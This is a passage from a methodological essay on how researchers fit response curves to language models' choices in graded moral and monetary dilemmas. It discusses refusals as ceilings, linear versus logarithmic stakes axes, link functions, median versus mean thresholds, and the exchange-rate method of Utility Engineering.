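Other behaviour does not fit any smooth S-curve from 0 to 1. In *Cash or Comfort?*, Cedro, Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues (2025) asked six models whether to accept money on a user's behalf for waiting, walking, hunger or pain. They tested 100 logarithmically spaced rewards from €0.10 to €1,000, five times each. Mixtral 8x22B refused every reward for a painful shock at half the user's tolerance, so the test gives only a lower bound of €1,000 on its price. DeepSeek V3 and Llama 3.3 70B sometimes turned down exactly €10, €100 or €1,000 while accepting other amounts in the same range. Keeling and colleagues found that Gemini 1.5 Pro and PaLM 2 avoided pain whatever its intensity.

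### How refusals imitate skew

Suppose that whenever a model answers, it follows a symmetric logistic curve with an indifference point of 100 people and a slope of 3 per tenfold increase. It also refuses in 5 percent of runs at every level, and the researchers count a refusal as not lying. The measured rate of lying then has a ceiling of 95 percent, while its floor is still 0.

| People protected | Lies among answered runs | Lies among all runs | Scobit curve without a ceiling |
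|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.7% | 4.5% | 4.5% |
| 100 | 50.0% | 47.5% | 47.5% |
| 1,000 | 95.3% | 90.5% | 90.5% |
| 10,000 | 99.8% | 94.8% | 98.7% |

The last column shows a scobit curve that runs from 0 to 1 and passes exactly through the first three rates for all runs. Its α is 0.62, and refusals account for all of this apparently substantial skew. The scobit curve and the true curve differ by at most 2 percentage points between 10 and 1,000 people. The gap is wider at 10,000, but it still amounts to only about 47 lies instead of 49 in 50 runs.

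An ordinary logistic curve is symmetric, so it can't represent the refusals as skew, and they distort its slope and position instead. A maximum likelihood fit to the first three rates for all runs gives a slope of 2.6 and an indifference point of 119 people. The correct indifference point is 108 if refusals count as choices and 100 if they do not. Adding the fourth level makes the fit worse, lowering the slope to 2.16 and raising the indifference point to 131. High-stakes data show a ceiling most clearly, but they also distort the fit most when it ignores the ceiling.

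A floor has the opposite effect. If a model lies in 5 percent of runs for reasons unrelated to the stakes, the curve seems to rise slowly from 0, as a complementary log-log curve does.

Position bias can create either limit or both. Suppose a share q of runs pick the label A regardless of content. If A always stands for the lie, the floor rises to q and the ceiling stays at 1, which looks like skew. If the researchers swap the labels in half the runs, the floor is q/2 and the ceiling is 1 − q/2, so the curve stays symmetric but is flatter. In *Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass* (2026), the decision model Laya changed its answer on 22 to 33 percent of items when the two options swapped places. On one item, it chose A with probability 0.83 in one order and 0.84 in the other. Averaging the two orders gives 49.5 percent for one option and 50.5 percent for the other, which looks like indifference.

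Refusals are also unlikely to be spread evenly. In Huang's study of moral dilemmas, 4.3 percent of the main trials were flagged as refusals, the great majority of them on two dilemmas about veterinary care. A study's average refusal rate is therefore a poor guide to the ceiling of any one curve.

### What ignoring lapses does to a fit

Psychologists call a response that ignores the stimulus a lapse. Wichmann and Hill give the example of an observer who blinks, and show how one such error can flatten a fitted curve. They also simulated lapse rates of 0 to 5 percent, using seven placements of six stimulus levels. When they fitted curves without allowing for lapses, slopes were up to 30 percent too low and thresholds were off by up to about 8 percent of the stimulus range. The errors were largest for placements that included levels near the ceiling.

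Collecting more data did not reduce the bias, but it narrowed the confidence intervals, so with 960 trials the true value was often outside the 95 percent interval. Fixing the lapse rate at a small value such as 2 percent worked only when the true rate was within about 1 percentage point of it. Wichmann and Hill recommend estimating the lapse rate but restricting it to between 0 and 6 percent, because it covaries with threshold and slope. This largely removed the bias in their larger samples, even though the lapse rate estimates themselves were poor.

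In *Fitting the psychometric function*, Treutwein and Strasburger estimated all four parameters together, using a prior distribution that favoured lapse rates below about 5 percent. When the true rate was 10 percent, the fit underestimated it, and the curve came out too shallow with a threshold that was too high. They explain that a wrong response at a high stimulus level could come from a lapse or from a stimulus that was still too weak, so a fit that allows too few lapses attributes some of them to weak stimuli. The fit to the invented model that refuses 5 percent of the time also has too shallow a slope and too high a threshold. Both sets of simulations fixed the shape of the curve, so the unmodelled lapses distorted the slope and threshold. If the skew were also estimated, it would absorb some of that distortion.

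A limit of 6 percent is too strict for some language models. Claude 3 Opus, for example, refused 78 percent of the time at one pain level. Researchers testing language models have an advantage over psychologists because they can count refusals in the transcripts. They can fit the curve to answered runs and report refusals separately at each level. In the invented case, this recovers the logistic curve exactly because refusals are unrelated to the choice the model would otherwise have made. But if the model mostly refuses when it would otherwise have told the truth, dropping refusals inflates the lying rate.

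Lapses that look like ordinary answers have to be estimated. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) include a lapse rate ε, the probability that a model picks an option uniformly at random. With two options, this gives the probability of choosing each one a floor of ε/2 and a ceiling of 1 − ε/2. They ran some scenarios ten times each, partly to help separate lapses from ordinary variability in choice.

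A lapse rate from one dilemma may not apply to another. In a theoretical model and simulation by Zhang, raising the incentives lowered the fitted lapse rates at both ends and made the curve steeper but hardly moved the threshold. If language models behave similarly, researchers need to estimate the floor and ceiling separately for each dilemma before interpreting any remaining skew.

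## Should stakes be placed on a linear or a logarithmic axis?

A logarithmic axis is the better default for countable stakes that span several orders of magnitude, such as numbers of people or amounts of money. Most of the evidence is indirect, because it concerns how models process quantities rather than how they make moral choices. For ratings such as pain intensity, neither axis has a clear meaning.

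### What each axis assumes

On a linear axis, going from 10 to 20 people matters as much as going from 1,010 to 1,020. On a logarithmic axis, going from 10 to 20 matters as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000, and going from 1,010 to 1,020 hardly matters.

With a logistic link, the choice of axis is an assumption about how the odds change with the stakes. In the two-point example, on a linear axis, each extra person multiplies the odds of lying by 1.011, so ten extra people raise the odds by about 12 percent from any starting point. On a logarithmic axis, each doubling of the number of people multiplies the odds by 1.34, so ten extra people raise the odds by 34 percent starting from 10 people and by 0.4 percent starting from 1,010.

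A model's choices could follow a logarithmic axis for two reasons. The model may barely tell 1,010 people apart from 1,020, or it may tell them apart but give each additional person less weight. Choice frequencies alone cannot separate these explanations. The axis is meant to describe how the model chooses, so the belief that every life counts the same is not a reason to use a linear one.

Changing the unit of the stakes, for example from euros to cents, leaves the fitted probabilities the same on either axis. Adding a fixed amount to every level also leaves them the same on a linear axis, but it changes the curve on a logarithmic axis because it changes the ratios between levels. A logarithmic axis therefore makes sense only when a stake of zero means "none".

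### A family that contains both

The linear and logarithmic axes are two members of the Box-Cox family, which has an exponent k:

g(N) = (N^k − 1)/k when k is not 0

g(N) = ln N when k = 0

Setting k to 1 gives the linear axis, shifted by one unit. The logarithm is the limit as k approaches 0, because N^k is then approximately 1 + k ln N. Values of k between 0 and 1 compress large stakes, but less than a logarithm does.

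| Exponent k | Axis | Extra people, starting from 1,000, that count as much as going from 10 to 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Linear | 10 |
| 0.5 | Square root | 85 |
| 0.25 | Fourth root | 262 |
| 0 | Logarithmic | 1,000 |

Researchers can estimate k along with the slope and intercept instead of choosing it in advance, but doing so takes many runs. In the invented data with three levels, the model lies in 20, 40 and 55 percent of runs at 10, 100 and 1,000 people. The first tenfold increase raises the log-odds by 0.98 and the second by 0.61. Within this family, each tenfold increase changes the log-odds by 10^k times as much as the one before, so the curve fits these data exactly when k = log10(0.61/0.98), or about −0.21.

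That estimate suggests more compression than a logarithm, but it is mostly noise. The two steps differ by 0.37, which is less than half the standard error of that difference (0.82). A negative k also gives the axis an upper limit, so the fitted lying rate can never exceed 77 percent, however many people the lie protects. It can therefore be hard to tell a strongly compressed axis from a ceiling on the lying rate.

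### Do language models compress magnitudes?

The smallest difference that people can detect between two quantities is roughly proportional to their size, a regularity called Weber's law, which a logarithmic internal scale would produce. *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (Cacioli, 2026) looks for such a scale in Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct. Cacioli gave the models short sentences, each containing one of 26 numbers from 1 to 1,000, and recorded their internal activations at the number. He then tested whether the distance between two activations tracked the difference between the numbers or between their logarithms. Cacioli repeated this with durations from one second to one year and distances from one metre to 1,000 km.

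The logarithmic pattern fitted better than the linear one in all 96 combinations of two models, three kinds of quantity and 16 layers. For numbers in Llama's best layers, it explained 83 to 88 percent of the variation in distance, against 14 to 32 percent for the linear pattern. A power curve fitted to numbers had an exponent of about 0.01, which makes it nearly a logarithm. But the method cannot rule out other smooth compressions, and for durations in Llama a power curve fitted better than the logarithm in 9 of the 16 layers.

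The models' behaviour matched this geometry only sometimes. Cacioli asked the models which of two differently worded quantities was larger, such as "three dozen" or "twenty-eight". Llama's accuracy rose from 75 percent when the larger quantity was 5 percent bigger to 89 percent when it was three times as big. The ratio between the quantities predicted accuracy better than the difference did for Llama and a third model, Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, but the difference was the better predictor for Mistral. Mistral is weak evidence for either axis, because it chose by position when comparing plain digits and scored only 50 percent. With durations and distances, Llama and Mistral did no better than chance, perhaps because the questions mixed units.

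Cacioli also changed the activations to see which layers affected the answers. In an early layer of Llama, pushing the activations along the direction that encoded magnitude moved the model's answers about four times as much as pushing them in a random direction. In the later layer with the clearest logarithmic geometry, the ratio was only 1.2. A model can therefore have a logarithmic representation that has little effect on its choices.

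In a second study, *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (Marks and Vollberg, 2026), nine models with post-training (the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant) rated how winning or losing £0.20 to £12 would feel on a scale from −50 to +50. When each amount appeared in its own prompt, power curves with an exponent below 1 fitted better than straight lines for all nine models. The exponents ranged from 0.01 to 0.37, far below the 0.88 usually estimated from human choices. Part of this compression may come from the rating scale, because a model that rates a very small win close to +50 cannot rate larger wins much higher.

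The compression nearly vanished when the models could compare amounts. Marks and Vollberg had two of the models, GPT-5-nano and Kimi K2.5, rate all the amounts in one prompt, and their exponents rose to between 0.87 and 0.98. When the models rated one amount at a time but could see their earlier ratings, the exponents were between 0.34 and 0.56. A version about stock prices produced the same pattern.

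The models' choices between gambles and sure amounts were also closer to linear than their isolated ratings. Five of the nine models took the gamble at least 94 percent of the time when it had the higher expected value, and at most 10 percent of the time when it had the lower. But most models preferred the sure amount when the expected values were equal.

Neither study involved a moral choice. The numbers in Cacioli's sentences had no consequences, and the largest sum in the ratings study was £12. It is also unclear which rating condition a graded dilemma resembles. The model usually sees one level of stakes per prompt, as in the isolated ratings, but it compares those stakes with a fixed alternative, as in the gambles. Researchers could test this by running the same dilemma with one level per prompt and with all levels in one prompt. If the second version gives a larger k, the axis depends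 on the format as well as on the model.

### The axes used for lives

Studies of moral trade-offs have used both linear and logarithmic axes, usually without testing the alternative. Mazeika and colleagues fit a logarithmic curve, U(N) = a ln N + b, to the value of each good to derive their exchange rates. They report that the curve often fits very well. This is the most direct evidence for a logarithmic axis in choices about lives, although a good fit does not rule out a square root or another compressed scale.

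Under their curve, the amount of good B that matches N units of good A is proportional to N raised to the power a(A)/a(B), so the exchange rate changes with quantity when the goods have different values of a. If that power is 0.8 and one unit of A is worth one unit of B, then 1,000 units of A are worth only about 251 units of B. A single number can summarise the exchange rate only if both goods have the same a, or if the researchers state the quantity at which they calculated it.

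Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models*, used a more linear scale. They gave six models nine dilemmas in which acting saves some people and sacrifices others, at seven ratios from 1:10 to 10:1. They reduced each ratio to its simplest form and subtracted the number sacrificed from the number saved, so 2:1 became 1 and 10:1 became 9. They fitted a straight line to the probability of acting.

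This coding combines features of both axes. Saving four people and losing two also counts as 1, even though the net gain is two lives, because only the ratio matters, as on a logarithmic axis. But going from 5:1 to 10:1 counts five times as much as going from 1:1 to 2:1, while a logarithmic axis would treat both as one doubling. Yang and colleagues used the slopes to show that several models became less sensitive to the numbers when the dilemma appeared as an image instead of text. An almost flat response looks flat on either axis, so the coding matters less for that conclusion than it would for an exchange rate.

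### Money on a logarithmic scale

Cedro and colleagues' study of user discomfort shows why stakes that span a wide range call for logarithmic spacing. They presented six models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, DeepSeek V3, Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x22B) with an offer, such as a refund in return for a later appointment, and the models could answer only yes or no.

To estimate a price, the researchers held the discomfort fixed and raised the reward from €0.10 to €1,000 in 100 levels, each about 10 percent above the last. They sampled answers at a temperature of 1, fitted a logistic curve to the individual answers and took its indifference point as the price. They repeated the fit on 2,000 bootstrap samples (drawn from the original answers with replacement) and reported the mean and standard deviation of the prices.

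The price of a 60-minute wait ranged from €0.20 for Gemini to €11.09 for Claude, a factor of about 55. The price of a 5 km walk ranged from €1.64 for Llama to €22.25 for GPT-4o. Most models switched from refusing to accepting within a narrow range of rewards, so their prices had small standard deviations. GPT-4o's price for a shock at half the user's pain tolerance was less certain, at €149 with a standard deviation of €30. Some other prices lay outside the tested range.

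Cedro and colleagues describe the spacing of the rewards but do not state whether the regression used euros or their logarithm. The choice makes little difference for a sharp switch, because both fitted curves must cross 50 percent in the same small gap between rewards. It could matter for a gradual switch like GPT-4o's.

Two patterns in the answers do not fit a smooth curve on any axis. The first is the refusal of exactly €10, €100 or €1,000, most noticeable for DeepSeek in the waiting scenario and Llama in the hunger scenario. A rising curve cannot drop at €10 and recover just above it. The cause is unknown but may involve how the numbers are written. Cacioli found that internal distances between numbers depend partly on their digit counts, though much less than on logarithmic magnitude.

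The second pattern appeared when the discomfort was zero. In at least one scenario, every model tended to reject or undervalue money offered for nothing, and some declined €1,000 for waiting 0 minutes. When Cedro and colleagues asked why, models often replied that the offer was suspicious. Asking for reasoning before the answer removed this behaviour in DeepSeek and GPT-4o in the waiting scenario and reduced it in three other models. It also made refusals at the round numbers much rarer, but made the switch from refusing to accepting noisier for all six models.

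### Ratings and verbal labels

Pain ratings are harder to place on an axis than euros. Keeling and colleagues took their numerical scale from clinical practice, where 0 is no pain and 10 is the worst pain imaginable, and used the ratings from 1 to 10 on a linear axis. For GPT-4o, each extra point multiplied the odds of choosing the painful option by 0.20. Using a linear axis means assuming that this factor is the same going from 1 to 2 as going from 9 to 10.

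Pain ratings fix only the order of pain levels, so neither axis has a firm basis. A logarithmic axis would need a rating of 8 to be twice as much pain as a rating of 4, and a linear axis would need the step from 3 to 4 to equal the step from 8 to 9, but the scale doesn't guarantee either.

The data do not settle whether a linear or a logarithmic axis is better. In logistic fits to the published counts for GPT-4o, the switch to avoiding the pain comes at a rating of 3.15 on a linear axis and 2.98 on a logarithmic one. The logarithmic curve fits slightly better, but the log-likelihoods differ by only about 1.2. Both curves rise too gradually between ratings of 2 and 3. GPT-4o avoided the pain in 0 of 50 runs at a rating of 2 and in 30 of 50 (60 percent) at a rating of 3, whereas the linear fit gives 14 and 44 percent and the logarithmic fit gives 11 and 51 percent.

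Verbal labels make the problem worse. Keeling and colleagues also described the pain as extremely mild, very mild, mild, moderate, intense, very intense, extremely intense or excruciating. They report a single per-step odds ratio for this list, which treats the labels as equally spaced codes from 1 to 8. The labels do not correspond to the numerical pain ratings in any obvious way. GPT-4o avoided "extremely mild" pain in 45 of 50 runs, but it avoided pain rated 1 in only 2 of 50.

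Some models' choices don't even follow the order of the labels. Command R+ never chose the painful option when the pain was "extremely intense", but chose it in 49 of 50 runs when the pain was "excruciating". No spacing of the codes can make a rising curve fit that reversal. When Keeling and colleagues offered pleasure instead of pain, GPT-4o chose the pleasurable option in all 50 runs at "extremely intense" but in only 23 at the top label, "exhilarating". They attribute these results to the models failing to distinguish the labels' meanings as intended.

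When the levels are words, reporting the choice probability for each label separately is safer than calculating an exchange rate from their numeric codes. The problem extends beyond pain. *Is LLM's Moral Decision Compositional?* (2026) codes the intensity of moral considerations such as loyalty and care as −2, −1, 1 and 2, and reports that one unit of loyalty offsets 1.57 units of care. That figure depends on the codes, which make the gap between the two middle levels twice as wide as the gaps at either end.

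### Zero stakes

A dilemma in which the lie protects nobody is a useful control, but it cannot be placed on a logarithmic axis because the logarithm of zero is undefined. A common remedy is to add a constant c to every level and use log(N + c). The choice of c determines how much the difference between protecting nobody and protecting one person counts. Going from 0 to 1 counts as one doubling if c is 1, but as slightly more than two tenfold increases if c is 0.01.

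The exchange rate can depend heavily on the constant c added to the stakes before taking the logarithm. Suppose a model lies in 2 of 40 runs when the lie protects nobody and in 16 of 40 when it protects 100 people. A logistic curve through both points has an indifference point of 210 people if c is 1 and 435 if c is 0.01. The result can also depend on the units, because adding 1 to an amount in euros is not the same as adding 1 to that amount in cents.

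The Box-Cox family can include zero without an added constant when k is positive, since g(0) is then −1/k. But a small k puts zero very far from the other levels. With k = 0.1, going from 0 to 1 person counts about as much as going from 1 to 1,000. With k = 0.5, it counts as much as going from 1 to 4. A single zero level in the data can therefore have a large influence on the estimate of k.

Published results suggest that zero stakes often differ in kind from small stakes. In Keeling and colleagues' control, which did not mention pain, all nine models took the maximum points in 50 of 50 runs. When the prompt attached pain rated 1 to that option, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 1.5 Pro and PaLM 2 avoided it in all 50 runs, and higher ratings changed nothing. These three models seem to have responded to the mention of pain rather than the amount. Similarly, Cedro and colleagues met suspicion when they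 offered money for no discomfort.

A better approach is to fit the curve to the positive levels only and report the zero level alongside it. If the model lies in 5 percent of runs when the lie protects nobody, the stakes cannot have caused those lies, so 5 percent is a direct estimate of the curve's floor, provided the dilemma is otherwise worded the same way.

### How the tested levels settle the axis

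When researchers choose which levels to test, they often choose an axis without noticing. If they test 10, 100 and 1,000 people and code the levels as 1, 2 and 3, they have put the stakes on a logarithmic axis. If they enter 10, 100 and 1,000 instead, most software will use a linear axis.

Stakes levels that are well spaced on one axis can be badly spaced on the other. On a linear axis from 10 to 1,000 people, 10 and 100 are only 9 percent of the range apart, so a linear fit predicts similar lying rates for both. In the invented data, the lying rates at 10, 100 and 1,000 people are 20, 40 and 55 percent. The linear fit gives 28, 31 and 56 percent, while the logarithmic fit is closer, at 21, 37 and 56 percent.

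Evenly spaced rewards would have failed in Cedro and colleagues' study. With 100 equal steps between €0.10 and €1,000, the second reward would have been about €10. Five of the six models' prices for an hour's wait would have fallen between the first two rewards, and the study could not have located them more precisely.

The range of the stakes levels matters as much as their spacing. Between 80 and 120 people, a logarithmic axis departs from a straight line by at most 5 percent of its length, so the two axes give nearly the same curve, and researchers could not tell which is right with any realistic number of runs. Between 10 and 1,000, it departs by up to 46 percent. To use data to choose between the axes, researchers therefore need levels that cover a wide range, with several in the region where the model's choices are changing. Equal ratios between levels are a sensible starting point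 for people or money, as long as the researchers also report whether they fitted the curve to the stakes or to their logarithm.

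## How much do these choices change the exchange rate?

In the lying example, the choice of stakes axis roughly doubles the exchange rate, while the choice of link changes it by about a third at most. Both effects shrink when researchers test levels just below and above the indifference point.

### The lying example on both axes

This table gives the indifference points for the two-point example (20 percent at 10 people, 40 percent at 100), which all eight curves fit exactly.

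| Link | Indifference point, linear axis | Indifference point, logarithmic axis | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complementary log-log | 133 | 234 | 1.8 |
| Logistic | 137 | 259 | 1.9 |
| Probit | 139 | 270 | 1.9 |
| Log-log | 145 | 313 | 2.2 |

The axis matters more than the link because the indifference point lies beyond the highest level tested. The logistic curve rises 0.981 in log-odds between the two levels, 10 and 100 people, and must rise another 0.405, or 41 percent as much, to reach even odds. On a linear axis, 41 percent of the step from 10 to 100 is 37 people, so the curve reaches even odds at 137. On a logarithmic axis, 41 percent of a tenfold increase is a factor of 2.59, so it reaches them at 259. On a square-root axis, it reaches them at about 165. Changing the link changes only the percentage, which ranges from 37 for the complementary log-log to 50 for the log-log.

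A linear axis can also give the higher figure. With the third level included (22 lies in 40 runs at 1,000 people), the logistic fit gives 468 people on the logarithmic axis and about 800 on the linear one. The observed rates now cross 50 percent between 100 and 1,000 people. The midpoint of that range is 550 people on a linear axis and 316 on a logarithmic one, so the linear fit puts the crossing higher.

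### Testing on both sides of the crossing

If the true choice probability rises with the stakes and is below 50 percent at one level and above 50 percent at another, the indifference point must be between those levels, whatever the link or axis. The fit only determines where between them to place it. The next table shows two invented models, both of which lie in 25 percent of runs at the lower level and 75 percent at the higher one.

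| Link | Levels 10 and 1,000, log axis | Levels 10 and 1,000, linear axis | Levels 50 and 200, log axis | Levels 50 and 200, linear axis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic or probit | 100 | 505 | 100 | 125 |
| Complementary log-log | 131 | 564 | 109 | 134 |
| Log-log | 76 | 446 | 92 | 116 |

When the link is symmetric and the rates at the two levels are equally far above and below 50 percent, the logarithmic axis gives the geometric mean of the levels and the linear axis gives their arithmetic mean. If the higher level is r times the lower one, the linear result is (1 + r)/(2√r) times the logarithmic one. That factor is 5.05 when r is 100, 1.25 when r is 4 and 1.06 when r is 2.

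More runs at the same levels cannot reduce the disagreement between the axes, but levels closer together can, and they need not make the estimate less precise. Suppose the choices of the model that lies in 25 percent of runs at 10 people and 75 percent at 1,000 follow a logistic curve on a logarithmic axis. With 40 runs at each of those levels, the standard error of the estimated indifference point is a factor of about 1.7. With 40 runs each at 50 and 200 people, where the same model would lie in 42 and 58 percent of runs, it is a factor of about 1.6, and the disagreement between the axes falls from a factor of five to a factor of 1.25.

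The same arithmetic applies to money. To measure how models discount the future, Mazeika and colleagues offered them a choice between $1,000 now and $500 to $30,000 after a delay of 1 to 60 months. They fitted a logistic function at each delay, found its indifference point, and divided $1,000 by that amount to get the discount factor. Suppose a model accepts the delayed payment in 25 percent of runs at $2,000 and 75 percent at $8,000. The indifference point is then $4,000 on a logarithmic axis, which gives a discount factor of 0.25, and $5,000 on a linear axis, which gives 0.20.

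### The median and the mean

The indifference point is a median. If each run has its own switching level, half of the runs switch below the indifference point and half above it. Researchers could also report the mean switching level, which sounds like a minor variation but is far more sensitive to the fit. For levels that cannot be negative, the mean is the area between the curve and the 100 percent line:

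mean = ∫ (1 − p) dN, from N = 0 to infinity

These are the medians and means for the two-point example on a logarithmic axis:

| Link | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Complementary log-log | 234 | about 3,000 |
| Logistic | 259 | infinite |
| Probit | 270 | about 570,000 |
| Log-log | 313 | infinite |

The logistic and probit medians differ by 4 percent, but the mean is infinite under the logistic link and finite under the probit. On the logistic curve, the share of runs that still tell the truth at very high stakes shrinks in proportion to N^(−0.43). The mean is the area under this curve, which is finite only if the share shrinks faster than 1/N. That requires a slope above 2.30 per tenfold increase in stakes, and the fitted slope is 0.981. With a slope of 4, the mean would be 1.86 times the median. The log-log link also requires a slope above 2.30, although its slope is in different units.

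A linear axis avoids the infinite mean, but the logistic curve on that axis gives some runs switching levels below zero, because it predicts that the model lies in 18 percent of runs when the lie protects nobody. The mean is 137 people, the same as the median, if these negative levels are kept, and 156 if they are set to zero.

### How economists met the same problem

Economists faced this problem decades ago in contingent valuation, a survey method for pricing goods that nobody sells, such as a cleaner river. In the most common version, each respondent sees one price and accepts or rejects it. Hanemann and Kanninen (1996), in *The Statistical Analysis of Discrete-Response CV Data*, compare this to a toxicology experiment. The price is the dose, the answer is the response, and the respondent's maximum willingness to pay corresponds to susceptibility. A fitted curve then estimates how willingness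 to pay is distributed across the population.

Hanemann (1984), in *Welfare Evaluations in Contingent Valuation Experiments with Discrete Responses*, showed how to make logit models of these answers consistent with utility maximisation and derived two types of welfare measure from them. The choice of measure turned out to matter a great deal. Kerr (2000), in *Dichotomous choice contingent valuation probability distributions*, credits Hanemann with showing that a logistic curve fitted to the logarithm of the price has no finite mean for some parameter values. In some studies that curve fits the answers better than one fitted to the plain price, so researchers had to choose between a better fit and a usable mean.

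Kerr fitted variants of the logistic, log-logistic, Weibull and exponential distributions to responses from a survey about improving water quality in New Zealand's Waimakariri River. Median willingness to pay hardly depended on the distribution, but the mean varied widely. The more flexible distributions fitted little better than the common ones, if at all, so goodness of fit was not enough to choose among the means.

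Kerr's medians are probably stable because the survey prices fall on both sides of the median, so it can be estimated by interpolation. In the lying example, the median has to be extrapolated, which probably explains why changing the axis alone doubles it. We can expect medians as stable as Kerr's in a trade-off study only if its levels closely bracket the crossing.

Economists call the difficulty at high prices the fat tail problem. It arises when many respondents still accept the highest price in the survey, so the rest of the distribution depends on the fitted curve. Parsons and Myers (2016) studied it in a survey about an endangered shorebird and found that the mean depended almost entirely on the highest price offered. They also found that in 60 percent of contingent valuation studies from 1995 to 2014, at least a fifth of respondents accepted the highest price.

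One remedy is to cap the switching levels before averaging, but the cap then largely determines the mean. In the lying example with a logistic link and a logarithmic axis, the mean is about 460 people with a cap of 1,000, about 2,500 with a cap of 10,000, and about 11,500 with a cap of 100,000. The median is 259 in all three cases.

Ready and Hu (1995), in *Statistical Approaches to the Fat Tail Problem for Dichotomous Choice Contingent Valuation*, point out that cutting off the tail gives only a lower bound on the true mean. They instead multiply the log-logistic curve by 1 − X/T, where X is the price and T is an estimated price at which nobody would pay. This gives a point estimate of the mean, but they warn that it is highly variable because it still extrapolates beyond the data.

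Theory doesn't determine the choice of curve in research on willingness to pay either. Czajkowski et al. (2022) write that researchers instead choose a distribution based on its fit, consistency with economics and mathematical convenience.

The median is the natural summary of a language model's answers to a graded dilemma. Economists have a good reason to want the mean, because multiplying it by the number of people affected gives a project's total value. Kerr notes that cost-benefit analysis requires the mean, whereas the median is enough to predict a referendum. But a model's repeated runs are not separate people whose losses add up, so their answers have no such total. Researchers who report an average threshold should state how they treated the tail.

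### How Utility Engineering derives its exchange rates

*Utility Engineering* calculates its exchange rates in more steps, and uses the link function and the stakes axis in separate ones. Mazeika and colleagues show a model two outcomes, such as different numbers of people from different countries saved from terminal illness, and ask which it would prefer. They collect 20 answers per pair, ten with the outcomes in each order.

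In the first stage, they treat the utility of each outcome as a draw from a normal distribution with its own mean μ and variance σ². The probability that the model prefers x to y is then:

P(x preferred to y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y))/√(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

This is a probit link applied to the difference between two utilities. It differs from an ordinary probit fit because the noise can vary from one outcome to another. Mazeika and colleagues fitted 1,000 parameters to 8,965 pairs for their main set of 500 outcomes. They chose an initial batch of pairs at random, then favoured pairs whose estimated utilities were close and whose outcomes had few comparisons so far.

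This first stage makes no assumption about quantity. Saving 10 people and saving 100 people from the same country are simply two outcomes, each with its own mean and variance. The stakes axis enters in the second stage, where they fit a curve to the estimated utilities of each good X:

U_X(N) = a_X ln N + b_X

The intercept b_X is the utility of one unit, because ln 1 is zero, and a_X is how much utility rises per unit of ln N. They drop goods that this curve fits poorly. To find how many units of X match N_Y units of Y, set the two utilities equal and solve:

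a_X ln N_X + b_X = a_Y ln N_Y + b_Y

N_X = exp((b_Y − b_X)/a_X) × N_Y^(a_Y/a_X)

The exchange rate is therefore constant only if the two slopes are equal. Suppose a pair of fitted curves has a_Y = 1, a_X = 0.8 and b_Y − b_X = 0.8. Under these same two curves, one unit of Y matches 2.7 units of X, 100 units match about 860 (8.6 each), and 1,000 units match about 15,300 (15.3 each).

The exchange rate also depends on the direction of the comparison. In this example, one unit of Y matches 2.72 units of X, but one unit of X matches 0.449 units of Y, which implies a rate of 2.23. Mazeika and colleagues combine forward and backward comparisons into a single reciprocal rate. This is harmless if the slopes match, but otherwise it hides a real difference between the two directions.

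The paper's best-known result is that GPT-4o trades roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. A reader in an online discussion interpreted the final step as finding the N at which N US lives have the same utility as one Japanese life. If that is right, the figure is the rate for a single Japanese life, at the bottom of the quantity range. The rate for a thousand Japanese lives could be higher or lower, depending on the slopes of the two utility curves.

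Even the constant ratio comes from the logarithmic axis. If utility were linear in N and the slopes were equal, equally valued amounts of the two goods would differ by a constant number instead. If one Japanese life matched 10 US lives, for example, 1,000 Japanese lives would match 1,009 US lives.

The normal link should matter much less. Switching to a logistic link would multiply all the utilities by roughly the same constant, which cancels in both (b_Y − b_X)/a_X and a_Y/a_X. The two links diverge mainly when one option is strongly preferred, and the sampling procedure tends to avoid such choices.

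However, small errors in the utilities can change the exchange rate substantially, because the formula exponentiates them. If the estimate of b_Y − b_X is too high by 0.1, the rate for one unit of Y is 13 percent too high when a_X is 0.8 and 65 percent too high when a_X is 0.2. Exchange rates are therefore least reliable for goods whose utility barely rises with quantity.

### Should the logarithmic curve come first?

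In the same online discussion, a critic who had rerun the released code objected to fitting in two stages. The first stage often misordered obvious pairs, for example by giving $600,000 a higher utility than $800,000. The critic doubted that the models had such preferences, because they answered correctly when the critic asked about such pairs directly. The likelier cause was noise, since the procedure never compares most pairs directly and infers their order from other comparisons.

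The critic also argued that such errors spread. If the fit wrongly puts $10 above $10,000, it also overestimates everything the model compared only with $10 and underestimates everything it compared only with $10,000.

The critic suggested building the logarithmic curve into the first stage, since the second stage imposes it anyway. With 11 countries and, say, seven quantities each, this would reduce the numbers to estimate from 77 mean utilities to 22, two for each country's curve. A more cautious version would assume only that more of a good thing is better, and fill in the comparisons that follow from that in advance. The critic proposed first checking that assumption on a sample of direct questions.

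Mazeika replied that the first stage was deliberately unrestricted because this fits the choices much better and allows a test of whether utilities follow a logarithm, which would be impossible if the method assumed one. He considered the close logarithmic fits a finding in their own right. A one-stage model would still need a separate variance for every outcome, which he thought clumsy.

He accepted that sums of similar size were sometimes ranked in the wrong order but regarded this as ordinary noise. When his team compared every possible pair, the dollar amounts were often in the correct order. As he recalled, comparing only a sample of the pairs gave utilities that had a correlation of 0.90 to 0.97 with those from the full comparison. He added that the sums of money were only background items in the terminal illness experiment, where nearly all of them ranked below the lives.

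Both positions are reasonable. Testing whether utility is logarithmic requires a first stage that doesn't assume it is. If the logarithmic form passes that test, a one-stage fit makes better use of the same answers and makes the exchange rate's uncertainty easier to calculate. Researchers could fit both models to the same choices and check how much worse the restricted, one-stage model predicts held-out pairs.

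The assumption that more is better also needs the pilot check. Filling in the obvious answers would erase real exceptions, such as the refusals of round sums that Cedro and colleagues found.

*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), which repeats the utility estimation, includes a check of this kind after the fit. For each religion, animal species or country, it calculates the rank correlation between the number saved and the fitted utility, then averages these correlations for each model. The average can reveal a very poor fit, but it can miss a single reversal. If seven quantities are in order except for one swapped pair of neighbours, the rank correlation is still 0.96.

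The same study counts each unparseable answer as half a vote for each option, which creates a floor and a ceiling just as random lapses do.

### How rewording compares

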